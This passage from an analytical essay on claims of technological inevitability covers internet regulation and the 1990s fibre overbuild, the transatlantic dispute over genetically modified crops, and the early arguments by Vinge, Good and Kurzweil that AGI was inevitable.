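The American government was also selective about what it regulated. It wanted stronger copyright protection, and in 1998 Congress made it illegal to break the digital locks on films and music. The government left most privacy questions to the companies that collected the data. At the state level, California legislators introduced four bills about the internet in 1994 and 258 in the 1999–2000 session, according to Justin Hughes in *The Internet and the Persistence of Law* (2003).

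Judges gave more weight than legislators to the idea that the internet was hard to regulate. In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the ban on indecent material, largely because websites had no affordable way to check a visitor's age, so the law would have restricted adults' speech too. Lessig complained that the court had treated the internet of 1995 as the only possible one. In 1998 Congress passed a narrower law, which protected commercial sites from liability if they checked age by credit card or digital certificate. Courts blocked that law too, and it never took effect.

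### Nailing Jell-O to the wall

In 2000 President Clinton used the claim that governments could not control the internet to argue for a trade bill. China was about to join the World Trade Organization, and he wanted Congress to give China permanent normal trading status. In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* (Clinton, 2000), he acknowledged that China was trying to crack down on the internet. "Good luck!" he said, and compared the attempt to nailing Jell-O to the wall.

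People often quote the joke as proof that Clinton was naive about China. *What Did Bill Clinton Say about China's WTO Entry?* (2020), a blog post that reprints one of his speeches, defends him as more realistic than the usual quotations suggest, except about the internet. He said that trade would not guarantee political reform and that China would choose its own path, but also that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand". Congress passed the bill that autumn. Exporters had lobbied hard for it, so it would be difficult to show that the prediction about the internet changed many votes.

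China began building its internet controls before Barlow wrote his declaration. At the start of February 1996, the government ordered networks to route all international traffic through channels run by the state telecommunications ministry. Equipment at these gateways now blocks foreign sites and cuts off connections that contain forbidden terms. Internet companies in China must delete banned posts and identify their users. The internet has spread to more than a billion users there under the kind of control that was supposed to be impossible.

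The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu explained in their 2006 book *Who Controls the Internet?* how governments can regulate the internet without reaching every user or every foreign website. A government can put pressure on companies within its borders that people depend on, such as internet providers, search engines and banks.

Their main example came from a democracy. In 2000 a Paris court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia, which French law prohibited. Yahoo replied that it could not tell where its visitors were, though it was already showing French visitors advertisements in French. The court's experts estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70 percent of French users from their internet addresses, and about 90 percent if it also asked users where they were. Yahoo had property in France that a court could seize, and in January 2001 it banned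 the items from its auctions altogether.

Goldsmith and Wu argued that control can be effective without being complete, because most people give up when something becomes inconvenient. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang later found evidence of this in China. In an experiment published in 2019, they gave university students in Beijing free software for getting past the filters. Clinton had assumed that people would seek out what their government was hiding, but access alone did almost nothing to get the students to read politically sensitive news. After a temporary programme encouraged them to visit foreign news sites, many kept reading those sites, and their political views changed.

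Barlow was closer to the truth about copying. American courts closed the music-sharing service Napster in 2001, but people went on exchanging songs through other services for years. Companies and courts did limit the practice, however, and cheap legal streaming later made it less attractive.

### The traffic forecast and the fibre boom

The most expensive prediction was about how fast internet use was growing. In April 1998, Margherio and colleagues wrote that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In one chapter they credited this to UUNET, a large internet carrier owned by the telephone company WorldCom. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) points out that they cited a telephone interview for the same statement in their introduction. The news agency AP then attributed the figure to the government. It also appeared in documents offering shares to the public, according to the marketing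 news site ClickZ.

Traffic that doubled every 100 days would double 3.65 times a year, growing by a factor of about 12.5. Over four years it would grow almost 25,000-fold, compared with 16-fold for traffic that doubled once a year.

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman, researchers at the telephone company AT&T, checked the figure against data that carriers and exchange points had published. In October 1998, they reported in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* that traffic had indeed grown about 100-fold over 1995 and 1996, but that in 1997 it had returned to doubling roughly once a year, as in the early 1990s. Their correction appeared six months after the Commerce Department's report, but executives were still repeating the old figure two years later.

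Simple arithmetic should have stopped people from claiming that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if traffic had grown at that rate from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of 500 million users would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most people then had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

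Companies laid cable for traffic that did not exist, increasing the length of long-distance fibre in the United States about fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Better equipment allowed each fibre to carry about 100 times as much, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2002) estimates that demand grew about fourfold.

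Demand for the whole network grew much more slowly than internet traffic because the internet was still a small part of the network. The table starts with 100 units of bandwidth at the end of 1997 and applies Odlyzko's growth rates for four years.

| Use of long-distance networks | Units at end of 1997 | Growth per year | Units after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
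| Private data networks | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Public internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

If the internet's ten units had doubled every 100 days instead, the total would have grown about 2,500-fold. An executive who believed in that doubling rate would have thought even a 500-fold increase in capacity was too small. James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that the supply of fibre could not possibly keep up with demand.

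In 2010 Odlyzko asked network engineers what they had thought of the figure at the time. Those who had worked with large networks since the early 1990s were sure by the late 1990s that it was false, but they did not say so in public. Some didn't want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders, and others found the figure useful when they asked their managers for money. AT&T's internet division told customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. Its own traffic was growing about fourfold, so its managers believed they were losing customers to rivals when their share of the market was doubling. Odlyzko adds that UUNET's executives had mostly been describing the capacity of their own network, which listeners mistook for traffic on the whole internet.

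Some investors believed that new capacity would create its own demand. A badly congested link between Switzerland and the United States provided a small test when its operators tripled its capacity in December 1998. Traffic rose briefly and then returned to its usual growth, which averaged 88 percent a year. Chipmakers could make Moore's law come true because they designed the chips themselves, but network companies could not make people spend more hours online by laying more cable.

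Odlyzko estimated that unnecessary networks cost $150 billion in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere, according to The Economist, as quoted by TaoSecurity. Prices for long-distance capacity collapsed, and many network builders went bankrupt. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, after its internal auditors found that executives had hidden billions of dollars in costs.

The forecast was one of several causes. The Telecommunications Act had opened the market to new competitors, investors were funding almost anything connected with the internet, and engineers improved fibre faster than most companies had planned for. But the forecast came before much of the spending, and executives cited it to justify building more. It is therefore better evidence that a prediction influenced investment than the forecasts of American electricity demand, which the utilities and the government had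 produced side by side.

The cables stayed in the ground after their owners failed. By 2002 Odlyzko was advising people to think of long-distance fibre as a free resource. Optics & Photonics News' *Too Much Fiber?* reports that many analysts expected networks to grow for years without new cable. Cheap capacity helped the video and online storage companies of the following decade, so the public gained something from the investors' losses. The gain was limited because most of the cost of an internet connection was in the last stretch to people's homes. Odlyzko calculated that long-distance transport cost only about $3 a month per broadband customer.

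### Zuboff's objection

The best-known attack on this way of talking came more than twenty years after Barlow's declaration, in Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, called the doctrine that computers must eventually record and connect everything people do "inevitabilism". She objected that it presents a business model as a property of the technology. Search engines and social networks can work without building a profile of each user. Google began using data about people's behaviour to target advertisements after the dot-com crash, when its investors wanted profits.

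Zuboff asked 52 specialists from 19 technology companies why so many people called this future inevitable. Nearly all thought the claim served the companies' financial interests. The interviews show that people in the industry recognised it as a sales technique, but they don't show that it worked on the public.

Her argument applies mainly to the form the internet took. A person can accept that almost everyone was going to use the internet and still think that tracking them was a choice. European law also treats tracking as a choice. The General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to have a legal ground for using personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta, which owns Facebook, €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

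In 2022 the European Union added the Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create, and the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the biggest companies can favour their own services. The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, €120 million against Elon Musk's social network X. The EU's internet laws have not ended tracking, and many Europeans know them mostly from pop-up requests for consent. In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening some of the data rules to help European companies compete.

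### Age limits

Governments have since returned to the problem that Congress failed to solve in the 1990s. In December 2025 Australia became the first country to require large social media companies to keep out everyone under 16. Companies that don't take reasonable steps to do so face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and parents face none. Goldsmith and Wu described this method, in which the government regulates a few companies instead of millions of users. By February 2026 the governments of Denmark, France and Spain had also proposed minimum ages of 15 or 16.

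Britain began requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages in July 2025. Within days, apps that disguise a user's location were among the most downloaded in the country. Some Australian children have also kept their social media accounts by lying about their age or using an adult's face to pass the age check. Barlow would have expected people to evade these laws, but a law can still change what most children do if only the determined ones get round it.

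The American Supreme Court has changed its position too. In June 2025 it upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify their visitors' ages. The justices were more conservative than those of 1997, but they also noted how much the internet and age-checking tools had changed. Lessig had made the same point in 1998, writing that "the net has no nature".

### Did the talk delay regulation?

In his 1997 article *Cyberspace Sovereignty?*, Tim Wu distinguished between states being unable to regulate the internet and states being able to but choosing not to for reasons of their own. The two situations look much alike from outside, because companies do as they please in both.

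American officials mostly chose not to regulate the internet. They believed that light regulation would help American companies dominate a new industry, and it probably did. In an official policy, they also cited the claim that rules would soon be out of date, so that claim probably had some influence. The clearest case is privacy. In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission concluded that self-regulation was not working and asked Congress for a law. Congress did not pass one, and the commission's new chairman dropped the request the following year. By then the commission had stopped treating regulation as premature, so the later delay was due more to politics and lobbying than to any belief that the internet could not be controlled.

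Evidence from other places weakens the case further. The European Union adopted a data protection law in 1995, before Barlow wrote his declaration, and applied it to websites as they appeared. But it also gave online companies broad protection from liability in 2000 and didn't pass its main laws on platforms until 2022. European officials had heard much less of Silicon Valley's rhetoric, but their citizens liked the same free services. China's leaders knew of the prediction that the internet could not be governed, and they treated it as a warning.

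The popularity of internet services explains much of the delay in regulating them in the democracies. Few politicians wanted to restrict services that voters used every day and did not pay for, until people could point to particular harms. Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how American intelligence agencies obtained data from internet companies. In 2018 newspapers reported that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users for political campaigns, and in 2021 a former Facebook employee leaked the company's research on teenagers. Parents who campaign for age limits complain about bullying, lost sleep and depression, and there is little sign of a backlash against the inevitability claim itself.

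Claims that the internet could not be governed probably mattered most in the United States between about 1996 and 2000, when internet companies were small and Congress was writing the rules that would govern them as they grew. Section 230 has protected them ever since, and Congress narrowed it in 2018 only for cases involving sex trafficking. A privacy law passed in 2000 would have met much less resistance than one proposed after Google and Facebook had built their businesses on personal data. Senator Richard Blumenthal had this history in mind when he opened a 2023 hearing on AI by saying that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media".

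## Genetically modified crops since the 1990s: wide planting in America, resistance in Europe

Americans began eating large amounts of genetically modified (GM) food in the 1990s, though most did not know it. A GM crop carries one or more genes that scientists have added in a laboratory, often from a bacterium. The American company Monsanto and a few rivals offered much the same seeds on both sides of the Atlantic. American farmers soon planted them widely, but the European Union (EU) lets its farmers grow only one GM crop. Many people, including the head of Monsanto, have blamed Europe's resistance on the way companies promoted the technology. Comparing Europe with America makes it possible to test that explanation.

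### What the first crops did

The first GM food in American shops was the Flavr Savr, a tomato that stayed firm longer. Calgene, the Californian company that introduced it in 1994, labelled the tomatoes, handed out brochures and printed a telephone number for questions. Shoppers wanted them, but Mohorčich reports that Calgene's scientists knew little about distributing fruit. They packed some lorries so badly that staff had to shovel the tomatoes out, and the product never made a profit.

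The crops that succeeded appealed to farmers. Monsanto's Roundup Ready soybean, which American farmers began planting in 1996, survives Roundup, a weedkiller that Monsanto also sold, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. Bt maize and Bt cotton carry a gene from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*, and produce a protein that kills certain caterpillars, so farmers need less insecticide.

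American consumers gained little from Bt cotton. The economists José Falck-Zepeda, Greg Traxler and Robert Nelson estimated that in 1996 American farmers received 59 percent of the benefit, Monsanto 21 percent and the company that sold the seed 5 percent. American consumers received 9 percent, through slightly lower prices that few of them can have noticed.

American farmers adopted genetically modified (GM) seeds quickly. GM soybeans took up 5 percent of American soybean land in 1996 and 15 percent in 1997 (Arthur, *It's hard to swallow*, the Independent, 1998). By 1999 they made up half the crop, and The Boston Globe's *Against the altered grain* (2001) forecast nearly two-thirds for 2001. Today more than 90 percent of American soybeans, maize and cotton are GM.

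Other GM crops failed in America too. Monsanto's insect-resistant potato disappeared after restaurant chains told farmers they feared campaigns about their chips. In 2004 the company dropped a GM wheat because farmers worried about losing customers abroad. Americans mostly accepted GM crops used for animal feed, oil and syrup.

### Unlabelled soya

British shoppers had already bought GM food. *The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study for the British Parliament, describes a vegetarian cheese made with an enzyme from modified yeast, and a tomato paste that two supermarket chains introduced in 1995–96. Some campaigners objected, but consumers received both products fairly well. The supermarkets labelled the paste clearly, and it cost less than ordinary paste.

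In March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease by eating beef from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. Ministers had spent years assuring the public that beef was safe. That autumn, shipments of American soya to Europe began to include Monsanto's genetically modified beans. Food companies put soya in about 60 percent of processed food, including bread, biscuits and chocolate, and shoppers could not tell from the labels which products contained the modified beans. Durant and Lindsey think the unlabelled soya changed the argument, because people had been deciding whether to buy a few labelled products and now nearly everyone would soon be eating unlabelled ones "whether they liked it or not".

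American farmers and processors had mixed modified and conventional beans because keeping them apart would have cost money. Marketing Week's 1997 article *Monsanto tackles a sceptical public* reports that Monsanto called separation physically impossible. That changed only when enough customers refused to buy. *The Pharmageddon Riddle*, Specter's (2000) New Yorker profile of Monsanto's head, recounts that in the late summer of 1999 Archer Daniels Midland, one of the world's largest grain processors, told its suppliers to keep modified crops separate.

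Some officials also talked as if nobody had the power to decide on GM crops. When four British conservation agencies asked for a moratorium, the agriculture minister Jeff Rooker replied that he was not sure the government was "in the driving seat". His doubt was reasonable, since the EU approved crops for all its members. In May 1998 Graham Blight, of an international farmers' federation, told a congress that GM plants "are going to be part and parcel of agricultural production".

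### Monsanto's advertisements

In June 1998 Monsanto began a £1 million advertising campaign in British newspapers. The company promised cheaper crops, fewer pesticides and a cleaner environment, but did not call GM food inevitable. In the headline it described food biotechnology as "a matter of opinions", and it included the address of Greenpeace's website.

In *Counter-spun*, the columnist George Monbiot (1998) called this debate "purposeless" because Monsanto would go ahead whatever anyone replied. He also admitted that campaigners had felt the battle was "all over bar the shouting". Then Prince Charles attacked GM food in the Daily Telegraph, and almost every British news outlet took up the subject. Monbiot's account fits the experiments on reactance, in which people resisted a change more when they thought somebody might still stop it. But it is one campaigner's impression, and the press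 would have covered a prince's opinion anyway.

Monsanto's pollster, Greenberg Research, measured public opinion before and after the campaign, and someone leaked the results to Greenpeace. The share of Britons who found GM food unacceptable rose from 38 percent in October 1997 to 51 percent in September 1998, according to BioWorld (1998), a biotechnology news service. Arthur puts the figure just before the campaign at 44 percent. By that measure opposition had risen seven points, and it was easy to conclude that Monsanto's £1 million campaign had caused the rise.

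But opposition was rising before the advertisements appeared. If it grew from 38 percent in October to 44 percent in May, it was gaining about 0.86 points a month, and four more months at that rate would have brought it to about 47 percent, about four points below the September figure. Greenberg also asked about the term "genetic modification". Negative views of it rose from 36 percent in October to 44 percent in May and 50 percent in September, which was only one or two points above the earlier trend.

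Differences this small are close to the normal error of an opinion poll. Other events that summer could also have affected opinion, including the prince's article and a television programme in August in which the scientist Arpad Pusztai said that GM potatoes had harmed rats. The campaign plainly failed to win over the public, but the figures are weak evidence that it made opinion worse.

It may even have worked on the people Monsanto most wanted to reach. edie's *Leaked memo shows "collapse of public support" for GM crops* reports that the company had aimed the advertisements at the "upper socio-economic segment". Greenberg found growing support for GM food among members of parliament, civil servants and the social elite.

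Monsanto had also overstated its case. In August 1999 the Advertising Standards Authority upheld four complaints about the campaign and rejected nine. Some advertisements had wrongly implied that Britain had approved Monsanto's GM potatoes and tomatoes. Another claimed 20 years of safety tests, although the company could document only 16. Monsanto (1999) apologised and suggested it had not thought enough about cultural differences between Britain and America.

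### How the supermarkets withdrew

Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, decided in April 1998 to remove GM ingredients from its own-label products, two months before the advertisements, so they cannot have been the reason. The larger chains hesitated. Greenberg interviewed managers at six of them that September and found that they resented Monsanto for, as they saw it, leaving them to win over the public. One complained that shoppers had been told, "Here it is, lump it." Another said the retailers "have not been given a choice". One was confident that people would come to accept GM food, while others saw an even chance of "losing to the pressure groups".

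The argument became a national crisis in February 1999, after more than twenty scientists signed a letter supporting Pusztai, whose experiments the Royal Society later judged flawed. For more than a week GM food was the main story in the British press and on television. The Daily Mail and the Express, rivals for readers, competed to campaign hardest against it. The Conservative opposition demanded a moratorium. That spring Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's and Tesco announced they would remove GM ingredients from their own products, and large food manufacturers followed.

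Lord Melchett, then head of Greenpeace in Britain, said later that "the battleground was really with the retailers". A handful of chains sold most of Britain's groceries, so campaigners had few companies to persuade. Once some chains had dropped GM ingredients, any chain that kept them risked losing customers for almost no gain, since the ingredients made food neither tastier nor noticeably cheaper. Mohorčich concludes that campaigns against a technology work best where buyers have more power over their suppliers than suppliers have over them.

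### What Shapiro admitted

In October 1999 Robert Shapiro, Monsanto's chairman and chief executive, spoke by video link to a Greenpeace business conference in London. Specter quotes him as saying that "our confidence in this technology and our enthusiasm for it" had "widely been seen, and understandably so, as condescension or indeed arrogance". Shapiro said Monsanto had thought its job was to persuade, and "too often we forgot to listen". He also said the company had antagonised more people than it had persuaded, according to The Irish Times' *Monsanto comes clean at a forum of its foes*.

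Shapiro was talking about the impression Monsanto had made. He did not concede that GM crops were unsafe or unnecessary, and he told the same audience that farmers could never meet the world's demand for food without them. In an interview with Specter, he had said that the use of modern biology in food and health "has to occur", for the same reason that people had always used the best tools they had.

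The "we" in his speech meant Monsanto, and as chief executive he could speak for it but not for its competitors, some of which were less committed to the technology. Novartis and AstraZeneca were about to combine their agricultural businesses and separate them from their drug businesses. Novartis had also removed GM ingredients from its Gerber baby food, and its head told Specter that no company prospers "by telling customers what is good for them".

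Shapiro also had a reason to blame Monsanto's failure on its manner rather than its products, since a company can change its behaviour more easily than it can replace a product that people dislike. Kingsnorth (1999), in *Bob's Box of Tricks*, dismissed his contrition as Monsanto's newest public relations ploy. Shapiro gave Specter another explanation that autumn, saying that the controversy was "about power" and that campaigners wanted a veto over new technology.

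Melchett told Specter that he found it "absolutely terrifying" to be told that GM food existed and so "we have no choice but to use it". This is rare evidence of an opponent objecting to the claim of inevitability itself. But Melchett was an organic farmer who wanted no GM crops at all, and a humbler approach from Monsanto would hardly have changed his mind.

### What Westfall said

Don Westfall's remark is better known among campaigners. Westfall, then vice-president of Promar International, a consulting firm near Washington, told the Toronto Star that the industry hoped that over time the market would be "so flooded that there's nothing you can do about it". He added, "You just sort of surrender." GMWatch's *Will You Surrender to the Hope of Industry?* (2001) reproduces the article, dated 9 January 2001.

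The article was about StarLink, a GM maize that American regulators had approved only for animal feed because they feared it might cause allergies in people. In autumn 2000 traces of it turned up in taco shells, and companies recalled more than 300 products. Westfall had just written a report on the affair, and Promar was selling the report for $5,000 a copy.

Westfall described a hope but mentioned no plan to carry it out. His firm's clients included Kellogg, Unilever and Aventis, the maker of StarLink, so he was well placed to hear what executives thought. But he held no office in the industry and named nobody who shared the hope. The companies he advised also had conflicting interests, since he expected food manufacturers to sue over the cost of the recall. He supported GM crops and spent most of the interview warning that consumers might reject them if companies and regulators handled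 StarLink badly.

Opponents used the quotation in their campaigns. The Edmonds Institute, a small American group, invited people to vote by email on whether they would surrender. Some events fit Westfall's description. The writer Naomi Klein reported that in 2001 Canada's largest grocery chain told suppliers to stop labelling food as free of GM ingredients, because nobody could be sure that it was. But Aventis stopped selling StarLink seed and bought back the harvest, and within a few years tests hardly ever found StarLink.

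Americans seem to have tolerated GM food more than embraced it. In 2018, more than twenty years after farmers began growing GM crops widely, the Pew Research Center found that 49 percent of Americans thought GM foods were worse for health than other foods. For most of that time, federal law did not require a label, so anyone who wanted to avoid GM food had to look for organic or specially certified products.

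### The halt in European approvals

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, had to ask national governments to vote on a GM crop before approving it, which gave ministers under pressure at home a way to obstruct approvals. Austria and Luxembourg banned a GM maize in 1997 even though the EU had approved it. Other countries added bans and delays in 1998, and the Commission began to give way, according to The Irish Times' *Genetic crop giants begin to feel the frost in Europe*. After October 1998 the EU approved no new GM crop for more than five years, though it never made this halt law. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM food.

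The United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the World Trade Organization over GM crops in 2003. Three years later a panel ruled that the EU had caused "undue delay" in handling applications and that six EU countries had banned crops without a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe, or whether the EU could require approval before sale. By then the EU had resumed approvals, starting with a sweetcorn for import in May 2004.

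New labelling rules had taken effect the month before. European companies must label any food in which more than 0.9 percent of an ingredient is GM, even a refined oil in which no test can find the altered gene. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed need no label. This exemption is important because most of the soya that European livestock eat comes from countries where nearly all of it is GM. The United States has required disclosure, with the word "bioengineered", only since 2022.

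Approvals for cultivation hardly resumed. The EU approved a potato for industrial starch in 2010, but its maker, BASF, gave up on it in 2012, and a court annulled the approval the next year. This left one crop approved for cultivation, a Bt maize from 1998, which farmers grow mainly in Spain.

In 2015 the EU let each country refuse to grow a GM crop that the Commission had approved. A government no longer had to show a danger to health or the environment, and could instead cite farm policy, land use or economic effects. Seventeen countries had opted out by that October, as had Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Belgian region of Wallonia. Regulators elsewhere seldom consider such reasons. A New Atlantis review of a book on the GM dispute points out that American agencies consider little except risk. The Food and Drug Administration received about 38,000 comments on a proposal to allow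 a GM salmon, and set aside all but about 90 because they did not address its analysis.

### Did the promotion cause the backlash?

Monsanto put the same beans into the same kinds of food in America as in Europe, without labels and without asking anyone. Yet polls show that American opposition rose by at most eight percentage points between 1995 and 2000. High-handed promotion alone was not enough to provoke strong public opposition, though it may have intensified opposition where other conditions favored it.

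Opinion surveys across Europe also count against the idea that Monsanto's behaviour in Britain was decisive. The table shows the share of people opposed to GM food in two rounds of Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, as compiled by Mohorčich.

| Country | Opposed in 1996 | Opposed in 1999 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 69% | 70% | 1 |
| Denmark | 57% | 65% | 8 |
| Greece | 51% | 81% | 30 |
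| France | 46% | 65% | 19 |
| Britain | 33% | 53% | 20 |
| Belgium | 28% | 53% | 25 |
| Netherlands | 22% | 25% | 3 |
| Spain | 20% | 30% | 10 |

Most Austrians opposed GM food before the dispute over soya had properly begun, and 1.2 million of them signed a petition against it in April 1997. Opposition rose faster in Greece and Belgium than in Britain, where Monsanto ran its best-known advertisements. Belgians had their own food scandal in 1999, when poisonous dioxins got into animal feed.

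Distrust of regulators is a stronger explanation, at least for Britain. Greenberg told Monsanto that the BSE beef crisis had damaged public confidence in scientists and government. In its focus groups, support for Monsanto's products fell when people heard that British food safety agencies had approved the seed. Durant and Lindsey found that a quarter of newspaper articles on GM food in January 1999 also mentioned BSE. An American agriculture official told British MPs in 1998 that American consumers had "great faith" in their regulators. Melchett disagreed about BSE, and the Greek and Austrian figures support him. He called the theory "extraordinarily Anglo-centric" because people also rejected GM food in countries where the disease had not been an issue.

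GM food was easy to refuse everywhere because it offered shoppers no benefit. Michael Lipton, a British economist who favoured the technology, told Specter that Monsanto would have had no such trouble if it had produced an egg without cholesterol. But American shoppers gained no more from the first crops than European shoppers did, so this cannot explain why Europe resisted them more.

Farmers' interests can explain some of the difference between America and Europe. American farmers grew huge quantities of soya and maize, and GM seed saved them work. European farmers grew little soya or cotton, and some, such as the French union Confédération paysanne, saw GM seed as a threat to small farms. Spain supports this explanation, because the corn borer, a moth whose caterpillars tunnel into maize, does serious damage there, and Spanish farmers took up the Bt maize that most of Europe refused.

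The two regions had also chosen different rules before the dispute began. In 1990 Europe adopted a special approval procedure for genetically modified organisms. American officials decided in 1992 to treat most GM foods like any other food. European campaigners could therefore try to block an approval vote, an opportunity American campaigners didn't have. Opponents of nuclear power also achieved more in countries whose institutions gave them a way to intervene.

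The best evidence that promotion mattered comes from within Britain, where people bought a labelled tomato paste and then protested against unlabelled soya, although the technology was similar. The comparison is imperfect because the paste was cheaper and went on sale before the worst of the beef crisis. But supermarket managers gave much the same explanation, complaining that nobody had offered them or their customers a choice. They were objecting to something that had already happened in their shops, and would have objected even if nobody had made predictions about the future of food.

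### Britain asks the public

The British government held a national debate, GM Nation?, in the summer of 2003 before deciding whether to allow commercial planting of GM crops. Being invited to speak might have softened people's views if they had rejected the crops mainly because nobody listened to them. Monbiot, in an essay republished by ColdType, complained that the debate had no advertising budget and that the government had planned discussions in only six towns, though local groups organised hundreds more.

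About 37,000 people returned questionnaires, and more than half said they never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain. The respondents had cared enough to take part, so they did not represent the country. A separate survey of 1,363 people that summer found that 36 percent opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it and 39 percent did neither. The organisers also held discussions with 77 people who had shown no previous interest in the subject. As they learned more, they accepted that GM crops might have some benefits, especially for medicine and poor countries, but they became more worried about the risks.

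Many participants suspected that the government had already made up its mind. That suspicion, after seven years of quarrelling, makes the debate a poor test of what honest consultation could have achieved in 1996. But the debate does suggest that the objections went beyond resentment of Monsanto. In March 2004 the government approved one GM maize, with conditions on how farmers could grow it. Its owner, Bayer, withdrew it three weeks later, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

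### Gene editing and the law of 2026

Breeders can use CRISPR to change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such plants came under the existing GM rules, which in practice kept them off European farms. The Commission proposed a separate law for them in 2023, and the European Parliament gave it final approval on 17 June 2026 after long arguments about patents and labels.

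*Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes how EU law divides plants produced by "new genomic techniques" into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a small number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified this, the law treats the plants much like ordinary ones. Seed sellers must still label the seed, but food companies need not label the food. Category 2 covers all other gene-edited plants, which stay under a modified version of the GM rules. Plants that tolerate weedkiller or make a known insecticide, the two traits that Monsanto sold in the 1990s, cannot enter category 1.

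Supporters of the law talked about drought, pesticides and competition with other countries. One said Parliament had "chosen innovation" (*Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*, Agriland), and Europe's main farm organisations called the vote a landmark. Opponents have returned to the complaint of 1996. An Austrian trade group for food made without genetic engineering objects that, for most of the new plants, shoppers won't be able to tell which products contain them (*Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung*, ARGE Gentechnik-frei, 2026).

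The law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until July 2028. Slovakia has asked the Court of Justice to annul it, and a German association of organic plant breeders has brought a second case in the EU's General Court, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Such cases often take well over a year, so breeders may have to prepare their first unlabelled crops before the courts rule on the law.

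## How AGI came to be described as inevitable, and how lawmakers took up the idea

Writers were calling AGI inevitable decades before anyone knew how to build it, whereas Monsanto already had seed to sell when people began arguing about whether anyone could stop GM crops. The most influential of these writers was Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. Executives and US senators have since repeated much of his argument.

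### Vinge's three mechanisms

Vernor Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, wrote in the magazine Omni in January 1983, "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own," according to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*. He called the result a singularity, comparing it to the centre of a black hole because nobody could see past it. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own work, he describes the article as his "first in-print fling" at the idea.

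Vinge set out his full argument at a NASA symposium in 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the debate about AGI, identifies three mechanisms in Vinge's paper that later writers kept using.

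One is accelerating progress. Computer hardware had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades, and Vinge based his dates largely on that trend.

Another is AI improving AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine more intelligent than people could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called this an intelligence explosion, and thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such a machine before 2000. Suppose the first one takes a year to design its successor, and each later machine takes half as long as the one before. Ten generations would take just under two years, and further generations would never push the total past two, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on adds up to 2. But if improvements also get harder to find, and every generation takes a full year, ten generations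 take ten years. Good's argument doesn't settle which case is closer to the truth.

The last mechanism is competition. Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He argued that each advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that banned the work would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

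Vinge's argument that the singularity is inevitable depends on competition. Better hardware and self-improving machines might determine when a singularity came and how fast it unfolded, but people could still decide not to build the machines. Richard Seed later argued in much the same way that human cloning was inevitable, but Vinge had a stronger case, because few people stood to gain from a clone, while almost any army or company would want a more intelligent machine.

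He was also less certain than his best-known sentence suggests. He admitted that a singularity might never happen, for example if single brain cells do far more computing than most researchers believed, and in 2007 he gave a talk on what would follow if it did not. He also wrote that "we are the initiators", and compared people to someone who starts an avalanche and has some say in how it begins. He claimed that nobody could prevent superhuman intelligence if it was possible, but that people might make it less dangerous.

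### Kurzweil's law and Bostrom's conditions

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later worked at Google, tried to remove the remaining doubt in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). He based this on what he called the law of accelerating returns. A single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, and then leveling off. But engineers replace it with another that starts from a higher point and climbs more steeply, as they replaced vacuum tubes with transistors and single transistors with chips. Kurzweil argued that progress across the whole series is therefore exponential.

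Kurzweil traced the pattern back past the first computers to the origin of life and the Big Bang, and called the singularity humanity's "destiny". He treated it as part of the history of the universe, which left people little to decide, whereas Vinge's argument depended on rival governments and companies keeping the work going.

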